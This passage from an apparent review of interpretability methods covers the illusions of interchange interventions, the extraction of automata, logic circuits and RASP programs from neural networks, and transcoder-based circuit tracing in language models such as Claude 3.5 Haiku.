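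Makelov and colleagues concede that this is consistent with their results and that nobody has a good definition of the true explanation of a network. They still consider this interpretation less likely. It would require every feed-forward layer between two communicating components to contain strong effects that cancel almost exactly, which seems implausible as a general pattern. The random-weights experiment also suggests that such directions are a by-product of linear algebra. Their argument assumes that layers and attention heads are natural units of explanation. In the three-unit example, rotating the coordinates turns the illusory direction into the one that carries the signal, so there is no fact about which direction is the real one. Doing the same in GPT-2 would require mixing the activations of different components.

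Wu, Geiger and others replied in 2024. Sutter and colleagues summarise the reply as arguing that the illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating interventions rather than a fundamental flaw, and that whether they count as illusions depends on one's definition of causality. The second point seems right for the three-unit network, but it is less persuasive for GPT-2, where a researcher usually wants to know which layer is responsible for a behaviour. Someone who concluded from the DAS result that this feed-forward layer handles the order of the names would wrongly predict the effect of swapping the whole layer.

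### Activations that no input produces

In the two-coordinate example, the swap produced (0, 1), although the second coordinate is 0 on every real input. Interchange interventions are supposed to avoid such values because, as Geiger and colleagues note, they set a variable only to values that it takes on actual inputs. But this restriction applies to each block of coordinates separately. The new activation has the source's value along (1, 1)/√2 and the base's value along (1, −1)/√2. Each value occurs on some real input, but no real input produces both.

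The theorem relies on the same gap. Its map treats ordinary activations and mixed codes separately, and because no input produces a mixed code, the map can be defined to give any chosen network response to each one. In GPT-2, the output of the feed-forward layer normally depends only weakly on the order of the names. After the swap along the illusory direction, this dependence was strong and reversed.

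An unusual activation doesn't always invalidate a test. Othello-GPT predicted the right moves for boards that no legal game can reach. This was good evidence because the researchers had adjusted the activation to match a probe's description of the board, not to produce those moves. DAS, by contrast, adjusts the rotation until the output is right, so it will use a dormant direction if it helps produce that output.

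The simplest precaution is to compare the activation after a swap with activations from real inputs. In hierarchical equality, a swap that makes both equalities False should produce an activation similar to the one the network computes for four different objects. Another precaution is to replace a component's entire activation, which avoids unnatural mixtures inside that component but can't isolate a single variable. With causal scrubbing, later layers can still receive combinations of activations that never occur naturally.

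Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the residual stream. Everything that earlier layers contribute at a token position passes through it, so no signal can bypass the intervention as it can bypass a feed-forward layer. They also recommend gathering evidence besides the intervention's effect on the output. They calculated which direction in the residual stream would most shift the later heads' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the direction DAS found was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They also confirmed that the heads in layers 7 and 8 that are thought to send the signal write to the direction DAS found.

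No single check catches every failure. Requiring a linear map rules out the theorem's construction but still allows the subspace illusion. Testing on new names exposed the problem with Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps, but it did not expose the illusory direction in GPT-2. Comparing rival algorithms, as Wu and colleagues did with Alpaca, guards against accepting the first one that scores well.

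| Failure | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment map carries out the algorithm itself | High IIA on a network that can't do the task | Repeat the search on an untrained network, then with a linear map |
| The map has memorised its training inputs | IIA falls on unfamiliar inputs | Test on names and sentence templates that training did not include |
| The swap activates a dormant direction | The effect disappears without the disconnected part, or when the whole layer is swapped | Run both comparisons, randomise the layer's weights, and search in the residual stream |
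| The swap produces an unnatural activation | Activations after the swap lie outside their normal range | Compare them with activations from real inputs that have the same variable values |
| Another algorithm explains the results as well or better | Rival algorithms have a similar or higher IIA | Test rivals on swaps for which they predict different answers, each against its own baseline |

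## Extracting automata, programs and logic circuits from a network

All the tests described so far need an algorithm that someone has already written down, whereas the approximation-first strategy needs only a class of simpler functions to search, such as short programs.

### The fitting problem

Let N be the network and g a function from the simpler class. The search tries to minimise

E[d(N(x), g(x))] + λ·C(g).

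The first term is the average disagreement between the two functions over inputs x drawn from a chosen source. In the simplest case, d is 0 when the outputs match and 1 when they don't. C(g) is the complexity of g, such as the number of states in an automaton, lines in a program or gates in a circuit. The constant λ sets how much disagreement the researcher will accept in return for a simpler function. Some methods minimise a sum like this directly. Others start with a very small function and enlarge it whenever they find an input on which it differs from the network.

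The approximating function has to match the network's outputs, even when they are wrong. If a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, its approximation should too.

Fidelity measured per token can overstate how often g reproduces the network's whole output. Suppose g picks the same token as the network 99% of the time, and the outputs are 100 tokens long. If mismatches are independent, only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the outputs match in full. Raising that share to 90% would require about 99.9% agreement per token. If mismatches are not independent, the share could be anywhere from zero, if every output contains one mismatch, to 99%, if the mismatches fill 1% of the outputs.

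*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) reports accuracy on both individual tokens and complete answers for small transformers that convert into Python code. In one task, the program reads 15 brackets of two types and labels the string after each bracket as balanced, incomplete or invalid. The best program got 99.35% of the labels right. If errors were independent, 91% of the strings would be fully correct, but 95.75% were, probably because a string that becomes invalid stays invalid, so one oversight causes several wrong labels. In another task, the best program got 75% of the tokens right but only 2.7% of the complete answers. These figures compare programs with correct answers instead of with another network, but the same arithmetic applies to both comparisons. A function that matches the network on familiar inputs may also fail to match it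 on new ones.

### Threshold circuits

Digital circuits were Douglas's example of a simpler class. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, use threshold gates, which output 1 when the number of 1s among their inputs is at least, or at most, a fixed number. For example, an "at most three" gate outputs 0 for the input 110011, which contains four 1s. AND, OR and NOT are special cases. With m inputs, AND is "at least m" and OR is "at least one". NOT is "at most zero" with a single input.

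Merrill and Sabharwal prove that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate any transformer whose numbers have limited precision, on the order of log n bits for an input of n tokens. That is enough bits to record a position in the text. Each circuit has a fixed number of input bits, so the simulation uses a different circuit for each input length. Longer inputs need more gates but no more depth, and a program with very little memory can write out the circuit for any length. Intuitively, the depth stays constant because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all positions in parallel.

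The theorem also implies that, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no such transformer can solve every system of linear equations, or decide for every grammar and sentence whether the grammar allows the sentence. These limits apply only to sufficiently long inputs and to a single pass through the network, not to a model that writes out intermediate steps and uses them as input.

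Merrill and Sabharwal suggest threshold circuits as a good way to express mechanisms that researchers extract from transformers, but they leave the conversion itself to later work. A rough estimate shows why a literal conversion would explain very little. A textbook circuit for multiplying two 16-bit numbers has 256 AND gates, 224 full adders of five gates each and 16 half adders of two gates each, so it has 256 + 1,120 + 32 = 1,408 gates. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and uses nearly all of them in one multiplication each to predict a token. The multiplications alone therefore take about

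124,000,000 × 1,408 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹¹ gates.

Reading the circuit at one gate per second would take more than 5,000 years. The gate count is only accurate to an order of magnitude. Including the gates that sum the products would add about a tenth, while building the fixed weights into the circuit would remove perhaps half the gates. Threshold gates with many inputs could reduce the number further. But a prompt of 1,000 tokens needs a copy of most of the circuit for every position, which brings the total to about 10¹⁴ gates.

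### Learning a circuit of logic gates

A logic circuit much smaller than the network might behave almost like it. Gradient descent can't search for this circuit directly, because the choice between gates such as AND and OR is discrete. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) describes a common solution, in which training selects one of 16 gates for each two-input node. (Two bits have four possible combinations, and a gate can assign 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 gates.) During training, the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, and smooth formulas replace the gates. For example, AND can become ab and OR a + b − ab. Each node outputs a weighted average of its possible gates, and gradient descent adjusts the weights. After training, each node keeps only the gate with the largest weight.

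Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, use an ordinary feed-forward network as a teacher for a circuit of this kind, which also learns how to wire its gates together. The circuit minimises

α T² KL(pᵗ ‖ pˢ) + (1 − α) CE.

KL measures how far the circuit's probabilities pˢ are from the teacher's probabilities pᵗ, after a temperature T has made both less extreme. CE is the usual penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct label, and α balances the two terms. On 20 tabular classification tasks, the teacher improved the circuit's accuracy by up to 15%, though the benefit varied between datasets. Some circuits were more accurate than their teachers.

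A circuit that is more accurate than its teacher must disagree with it on some inputs, so it can't be a perfectly faithful account of the teacher. Unless α is 1, the training rewards correct answers as well as agreement with the teacher. This suits Suh and Jha, who want accurate classifiers that people can read, but someone who wants to explain the teacher should set α to 1 and report how often the circuit and the teacher agree.

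Suh and Jha knew of no earlier work that distilled a neural network into gates trained in this way. In 2020, Brudermueller and colleagues had converted trained networks into logic gates by rounding their activations, which reduced accuracy. *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) applies a logic-gate network to English–German translation, but trains it on translation data rather than copying an existing network.

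### Automata from recurrent networks

A finite automaton can read inputs of any length, unlike a single circuit. It has a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and input symbol. The state after the last symbol determines whether the automaton accepts the string. For example, an automaton that accepts strings with an even number of 1s needs two states.

Recurrent networks also read one symbol at a time and update a state, but their state is a vector of real numbers. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav turned such networks into automata with L*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton from the answers to membership queries (should this string be accepted?) and equivalence queries (is this proposed automaton correct?). A "no" to an equivalence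 query must include a counterexample.

The network can answer a membership query by processing the string. Equivalence queries are harder, because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer with a second, cruder automaton, whose states are regions of the network's state space:

1. Start by treating the entire state space as one region.
2. Run the network and the proposed automaton on the same strings, and record which of the automaton's states corresponds to each region.
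3. If two strings end in the same region but in different states of the proposed automaton, find a continuation that should separate them, and run both extended strings through the network.
4. If the proposed automaton is wrong about either string, return that string as a counterexample, so that L* can propose a better automaton.
5. If the crude automaton is wrong instead, split the region in two and begin the comparison again.
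6. Stop when the two automata agree or time runs out.

Every counterexample is a string on which the network and the proposed automaton differ, so the automaton gains states only when the network's behaviour requires them. But the two automata can agree and still differ from the network.

Weiss and colleagues' method recovered the correct automaton for seven standard test languages in under two seconds each. They also trained networks with up to 500 hidden units on random ten-state automata. Of nine automata extracted from these networks, eight had 10 or 11 states and one had 155. On average, the extracted automata matched their networks' output on at least 99.8% of test strings, even when the strings were 1,000 symbols long. An older method, which divides the range of each entry of the state vector into equal intervals, often produced over 60,000 states on the same networks and had not finished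 after 1,000 seconds.

No finite automaton can check brackets nested to every depth, because it would have to remember an unlimited number of open brackets. Weiss and colleagues extracted a series of automata from networks trained on balanced brackets. Each automaton was correct up to some depth, and each counterexample increased that depth by one. For one network, the series reached depth 8 and agreed with the network on 99.98% of its training strings. With random sampling for counterexamples, it reached only depth 2. Their own method also found an unbalanced string that this network accepted, although the network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Fitting an automaton to the rules of bracket matching would not have revealed this error.

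The method works only if a small automaton can represent what the network has learned. Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, yet it wrongly accepted "25.net". After about three minutes, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to random. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned.

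### From states to formulas

An automaton lists each transition separately, even when a short formula would cover all of them. The automaton that checks whether a string has an even number of 1s has four transitions, which all follow from the rule that the new state is the old state XOR the new bit. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automate the search for such formulas with a method called MIPS.

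MIPS trains a recurrent network on a task, then converts it into a finite state machine by using an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs data, to represent its states as integers. MIPS then uses symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, to find a Boolean or integer formula for the machine's behaviour, and writes it as Python code.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, solved 30 by writing code but failed on 13 that MIPS solved, so the two methods together solved 43. MIPS doesn't learn from human-written code, so it can in principle find a program that nobody has published, but it only works on tasks that a small recurrent network can learn.

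### Rules for a transformer that solves 2-SAT

A transformer has no single state that it updates from one symbol to the next. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) therefore kept the division into layers and fitted simple rules where they could not understand a layer by inspecting it. Their network solves 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. Each clause joins two variables, or their negations, with "or", and every clause has to be true. For example, (x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂) is satisfiable, because it is true when x₀ is true and x₁ and x₂ are false.

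The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, which allow at most 2⁵ = 32 assignments. A transformer with two blocks, each containing an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly.

In the first block, the position of the second variable in each clause attended mainly to itself and to the variable before it. Palumbo and colleagues concluded that this block parses the tokens into a list of clauses. Attention in the second block did not explain the answer. Only 34 of the 512 hidden units in that block's feed-forward layer had a noticeable effect, and all 34 pushed the answer towards "satisfiable".

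Palumbo and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each of the 34 units. Each tree took 32 true-or-false values as input, showing whether the formula is true under each assignment, and predicted whether the unit's activation exceeded 0.5. They also tried simpler rules, in which a unit is active whenever the formula is true under at least one assignment from a certain set. In both versions, the network evaluates the formula under the assignments and outputs "satisfiable" if any of the 34 units is active.

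To test this explanation, they needed one function to translate activations into the explanation's terms, such as a list of clauses, and another to translate these back into activations. They then stated four axioms:

- Prefix equivalence: after each step, the explanation run from the beginning is in the same state as the network.
- Component equivalence: each step of the explanation gives the right next state when it starts from the network's actual state.
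- Prefix replaceability: the network's answer stays the same if the explanation replaces all the steps up to some point.
- Component replaceability: the network's answer stays the same if the explanation replaces any single step.

An explanation could pass the component tests and fail the prefix tests if small errors accumulate across steps. Palumbo and colleagues estimated how often each condition fails on test formulas and reported the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

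The parser identified the clauses correctly in every test formula, apart from the order of the two variables within a clause. Even so, replacing the first block with the parser changed the network's answer about 4% of the time. For the hidden layer of the second block, the errors were as follows:

| Error | Decision trees | Simpler rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about which units are active | 18.2% | 30.9% |
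| Replacement changes the network's answer | 1.3% | 0.3% |

A formula counts as an error in the first row if the explanation is wrong about even one of the 34 units. If mistakes about different units were independent, an error rate of 18.2% would mean that each tree is correct about 99.4% of the time.

The simpler rules are better at reproducing the network's answers but worse at describing what happens inside it. This is probably because they solve 2-SAT perfectly, as they do if their sets of assignments together cover all 32 possibilities. They would then disagree with the network only on the 0.24% of formulas that it gets wrong. A researcher who measured fidelity by outputs alone would prefer these rules, largely because they describe the task well. Palumbo and colleagues make a related criticism of interchange-intervention accuracy, which also doesn't compare internal states directly.

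The low error rates in the second row also depend on how Palumbo and colleagues translated the explanation back into activations. They set every active unit to 2, well above the threshold of 0.5. Without this amplification, the replacement changed the answer on about 25% of formulas for the decision trees and 13.5% for the simpler rules. The strength of a unit's activation apparently matters, and describing units only as active or inactive omits it.

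### RASP, a language for transformers

The explanation of the 2-SAT network covers only formulas with ten clauses. To describe what a transformer does on inputs of any length, researchers often use RASP, a programming language that *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced. RASP's operations correspond to parts of a transformer, so a transformer can carry out any RASP program.

A RASP program works with sequences of the same length as the input. For the input "hello", an example from *Tracr* (2023), the built-in sequence "tokens" is [h, e, l, l, o] and "indices" is [0, 1, 2, 3, 4]. A program can change each entry separately, as a feed-forward layer does. For example, multiplying "indices" by three gives [0, 3, 6, 9, 12]. A program can also move information between positions using two operations. "Select" compares every pair of positions and returns a table of 0s and 1s, and "aggregate"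 averages the values at the selected positions. Together they correspond roughly to an attention head.

Suppose a program has to count how often each letter of "abbc" occurs. Selecting the positions with the same letter gives the rows 1000, 0110, 0110 and 0001. Counting the 1s in each row gives 1, 2, 2 and 1.

Researchers can work out from a RASP program the minimum number of layers and the maximum number of attention heads that a transformer needs to run it. According to *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), short RASP programs define functions that are easy for transformers to represent. Program length is therefore a natural choice for the complexity term C(g). Tracr compiles RASP programs into transformer weights, which gives researchers test networks whose algorithms they already know.

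### Transformers that convert to code

Getting from weights back to a program is harder, and an arbitrary transformer may not correspond to any short one. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, got around this by training only transformers that they could convert. They imposed three main constraints:

- Every variable has its own block of entries in the vector at each position. A layer writes its result to a new block instead of adding it to a shared sum.
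- An attention head reads one variable for each of its inputs. For every value at the current position, it looks for one particular value elsewhere and copies information from the nearest match. Some heads count the matches instead.
- A feed-forward layer is a lookup table for a small number of variables.

As with logic gates, training starts with mixtures of the possible choices and gradually sharpens them. The most probable choice then becomes final, and a program translates the network into Python code. By construction, the code computes exactly the same function as the finished network, but this method makes the network less accurate.

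On seven algorithmic tasks with short inputs, these Transformer Programs did well in all but one:

| Task | Accuracy per token |
|---|---|
| Count each letter | 100.0% |
| Sort | 99.83% |
| Reverse | 99.79% |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.30% |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.09% |
| Count the letters that are equally frequent | 98.40% |
| List the letters by frequency | 75.69% |

The learned programs also worked on a practical language task, marking the names of people, places and organisations in news sentences of up to 32 words. Their F1 score was 76.1, against 70.5 for a standard transformer and 66.2 for a rule that gives each word its most common label. But standard transformers did better on most of the algorithmic tasks, by more than 50 percentage points with the longest inputs and largest vocabularies. Friedman and colleagues attribute this mainly to the training process, because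 they could write perfect programs by hand for many tasks on which training failed to find one.

The programs are not always easy to understand. One that sorts up to eight tokens is about 300 lines long and relies partly on rules of thumb. One of its attention heads attends to a 1 when the program is filling early positions and to a 4 when it is filling later ones. By comparison, a person can write a RASP program for sorting that needs only two layers with one head each.

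Lee and colleagues found that replacing the mixtures with definite choices can greatly reduce accuracy. At one point in training, an addition model got 90.50% of complete answers right, but the program extracted from it at that point got the digits of the answer exactly right only 14.16% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also found a case where reading the code helped. A program for counting tokens had answered every test input correctly, but a formal verifier found that it answered six when given seven 4s in a row. Reading the code showed that the program counted to seven correctly but had no label for seven, because none of its training examples needed one. After they added examples with larger counts, five retrained models were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven values. Testing every possible input leaves no doubt about accuracy, but it is feasible only for very small tasks.

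Lee and colleagues had less success with the programs that list tokens by frequency. Each has more than 2,000 lines of Python and 96 learned components. They could trace individual errors, such as a correct count that lowered the score of the right answer too much. But although the individual lines are readable, the programs were too complicated for them to recover the complete algorithm.

### Decompiling ordinary transformers

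In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from small GPT-2-style transformers that they had trained without any such constraints. Their method first rewrites the whole transformer as a program in a version of RASP, with a separate variable for every path information can take through the layers. The rewriting is exact if the network's normalisation steps, which rescale each vector according to its spread, can be replaced by fixed linear operations. Many of the program's matrices relate tokens and positions to each other instead of arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream, so a person can read them as tables.

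This program is far too long because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. The second stage shortens it by minimising the difference between the program's output probabilities and the network's, plus a penalty for the number of parts kept. This is almost the original fitting problem. Where possible, the method then replaces learned matrices and functions with simple named operations, such as "select the previous position".

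Huang and colleagues accept a program if it matches the network on at least 90% of inputs. An input counts as a match only if the program and the network make the same prediction at every position scored during training, so the standard is much stricter than 90% agreement per token.

One network finds the most frequent character in a string. For a version with four layers and four heads per layer, the exact program had 16,201,616 lines, which the method reduced to three. The short program calculates each character's share of the string, uses the shares as scores, and converts the scores to a prediction. For a network that copies strings without repeated tokens, the method found the two steps of an induction head without guidance.

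Success in decompiling a network depended on whether it had learned a general procedure. Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For all eight algorithmic tasks on which some networks still worked on the longer inputs, they could decompile such networks, but they could not decompile the networks that failed on these inputs. For formal languages, they decompiled 9 of the 14 networks that worked on longer inputs and none of the three that didn't. They interpret a failure to decompile a network as evidence that it contains no short program, but the method can also miss a program that exists, for example if the normalisation steps are not close to linear.

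Each network learned a single artificial task and had at most four layers, with vectors of up to 256 entries. By Douglas's formula, the largest would have about 3 million weights, compared with 124 million parameters in GPT-2 small. Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple RASP program could describe a whole language model, because its training data are so varied. They find it more plausible that a language model contains short programs for particular tasks, as induction heads suggest, but they have not yet tried to extract one.

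## Replacing the layers of a language model with sparse features

People can understand an approximation of a large language model only if its parts mean something on their own. Single neurons rarely do, because many of them mix unrelated concepts, and an exact conversion into logic gates would preserve the mixture. Researchers who study large models have therefore turned to approximating functions with very wide layers, in which only a few units, called features, are active at a time.

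### Why neurons mix concepts

One likely cause is superposition. A network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many concepts.

Suppose a network stores three concepts in an activation with only two entries, using the directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, the activation is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. A later layer that sets negative values to zero recovers the first concept exactly. If the first two concepts are both present, the activation is (½, √3/2) and the dot products are ½, ½ and −1. Setting the negative value to zero leaves the correct two concepts, but at half strength.

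The arrangement works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together. However, the first entry of the activation is nonzero for all three, so anyone looking only at that entry would see a neuron that responds to unrelated things. With thousands of dimensions, far more directions can be almost perpendicular, and they interfere less with each other.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If few concepts are present at any one time, it may be possible to find their directions from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this. It computes

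f = TopK(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂,

where x is an activation and f is a much longer vector of features. TopK keeps the k largest entries of f and sets the others to zero. Training minimises ‖x̂ − x‖², so the columns of W₂ become a set of directions from which the network can rebuild any activation using only k of them.

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are present at one point in the model, but not how the model computed them. A transcoder has the same form and a different target. It receives the input of a feed-forward layer and has to reproduce that layer's output. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, used the version

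g(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + Sx + b₂,

and minimised the average of ‖g(x) − F(x)‖², where F is the original feed-forward layer. The matrix S handles whatever part of the layer's computation is linear. After training, the transcoder can take the layer's place in the model.

In the fitting problem, the squared error measures disagreement and the number of active features measures complexity. A transcoder is wider than the original layer and has more parameters. It is simpler only in that few of its features are active on any given token, and this is the only reason it helps a reader.

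### Letting a feature write to later layers

When each layer has its own transcoder, the same concept can appear as many separate features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that a feature may persist through several layers, and each layer's transcoder tends to learn it again. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer but can write to the output of that layer and every later one.

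Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders at Anthropic. If xₖ is the activation entering layer k, the features there are

aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ),

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The estimate of the feed-forward layer's output yₖ is

ŷₖ = D₁ₖa₁ + D₂ₖa₂ + … + Dₖₖaₖ,

where Dⱼₖ contains the vectors that the features of layer j write to layer k. Training minimises

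Σₖ ‖ŷₖ − yₖ‖² + λ Σₖ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dₖᵢ‖ · aₖᵢ),

where aₖᵢ is the activation of feature i in layer k, and dₖᵢ joins together all the vectors it writes. Since tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, the second term roughly counts the active features. The constants λ and c set how heavily and how sharply it does so.

Cross-layer transcoders give shorter explanations. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a chain of seven steps in which every feature represented Copenhagen, and the cross-layer version replaced that chain with features in layer 1. This also gives the replacement a different causal structure from the model, which may pass the information along in stages.

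Training takes a lot of computation but is feasible outside large companies. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, would take about 210 hours on one H100 graphics processor, and training 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours.

### Circuit tracing, step by step

Ameisen and colleagues first replaced all the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer research model at once with the transcoder, leaving the attention layers unchanged. With 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. The 50% figure is for the research model only.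 The team also applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, for which the largest transcoder had 30 million features, with 235 active per token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model.

A replacement that is wrong half the time on these tokens is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so the second step builds a "local" version for one prompt. It fixes every attention weight and normalisation denominator at the value the original model computed on that prompt. It also adds an error term, yₖ − ŷₖ, at every layer and position. The local version therefore reproduces all the original model's activations and outputs exactly.

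This exact match is not evidence that the features are right. Features that always contributed zero would match just as well, because the error terms would then contain the entire output of every feed-forward layer. The important measure is how much of that output comes from the features rather than the error terms.

With attention and normalisation fixed, everything between one feature and the next is linear, so contributions simply add up. If feature s has activation aₛ, its contribution to feature t is

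A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t),

where w measures how strongly the vectors that s writes point in the direction that t reads, summed over every route through the residual stream and the attention heads. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6 to a "say Austin" feature. It contributes 1.2. If a "capital" feature adds 0.5 and an error term adds −0.2, the total is 1.5, and "say Austin" becomes active if its threshold is lower than that.

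These contributions form an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the next step is pruning. The program takes the absolute value of every contribution and scales the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting table, A² covers paths of two steps, A³ covers paths of three steps, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

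B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

Keeping only the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 connections. For one prompt about an acronym, 55 nodes remained.

A person then labels each feature by reading passages where it is active and looking at which tokens it promotes, and groups features with similar roles. When the research model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features responded to "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered here, so Ameisen and colleagues treated the three features as a unit. None of the automated grouping methods they tried was good enough.

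In the last step, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature.

Some of this agreement is automatic. The interventions keep the attention weights fixed, so the direct effect of one feature on the next follows from the same arithmetic as the graph. Only the indirect effects and the changes in output test the graph. The researchers typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, and they often had to set features to values well below zero to change an answer.

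### What the graph leaves unexplained

The graph shows what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended to that position. For some prompts, the reason it attended there is the whole explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". An induction head would attend to the word after the earlier "Aunt" and copy it, but the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one.

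The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active after the correct option's letter, but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

The error terms leave a different kind of gap, because they feed into features but nothing in the graph feeds into them. A path traced back to an error term stops there. In one test, a prompt with scrambled spelling asked for malware, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Transcoders probably do worst on unusual text like this because they train mainly on ordinary text. This weakness makes the method less useful for studying attempts to evade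 a model's safeguards.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the state's capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

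The graph contained both an indirect and a direct route. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and "capital" features activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. Together, these two groups activated "say Austin". "Dallas" also connected directly to "Austin".

Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but had little effect on the features that promote naming a capital, and the model then named other state capitals. Suppressing those capital features instead made the model give answers that were not capitals.

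In the most specific test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the intermediate step. They ran the model on the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and recorded the "California" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the original prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". For places that are not US states, they had to activate the features more strongly, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into this computation.

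This is close to an interchange intervention, but the researchers did not have to search for a part of the activation that behaves like the variable "state". The transcoder had already produced features they could label. However, they chose a prompt for which they had a two-step algorithm in mind, so the example provides little evidence about whether the method can uncover an algorithm nobody expected.

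A study of rhyming couplets is better evidence for that. In one couplet, the first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the second line. Changing the features at the line break altered the final word, while making the same change at other positions had no effect. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

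These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they note that this is hard to quantify. Even in those cases, they describe only a small part of what the model does on the prompt.

Other groups can now repeat this kind of work on open models. Anthropic released tools for it, and *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library, which people can also use through the website Neuronpedia. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders at scale. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that process images as well as text. It uses a separate transcoder for each layer and still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

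*DifFRACT* (2026) applies this method to image generators, including FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. It finds that influence on the picture moves from the part of the network that handles the text to the part that handles the image as generation proceeds. The interventions were somewhat imprecise. In an experiment on colour with Stable Diffusion 3.5, changing the features chosen from the graph still destroyed a third of the objects in the images.

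### Rewriting a layer in English

Circuit tracing depends on short labels for features, such as "Texas". Paulo and Belrose tested how much of a feature's behaviour these labels capture by trying to run a model on the labels alone.

One experiment used a transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time, to replace the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M. A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each feature from passages where that feature was active. Llama 3 8B then replaced the part of the transcoder that computes the features. It read each explanation together with a piece of text and rated from zero to ten how active the feature should be on the last token. The transcoder's second half turned these ratings into the layer's output. For 10,000 pieces of text, this took about 327 million ratings.

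Llama's ratings were much too high overall, so Paulo and Belrose rescaled them to match how often and how strongly each feature is normally active. They measured the damage by finding the point in Pythia's own training at which it had performed equally badly:

| Change to the sixth feed-forward layer | Equivalent share of the training data |
|---|---|
| Transcoder in place of the layer | about 25% |
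| All features predicted from their explanations | 10–15% |
| Output set to zero | about the same as with the explanations |

Replacing the layer with the explanations worked hardly better than removing it. Without the rescaling, the model performed like one that had barely been trained.

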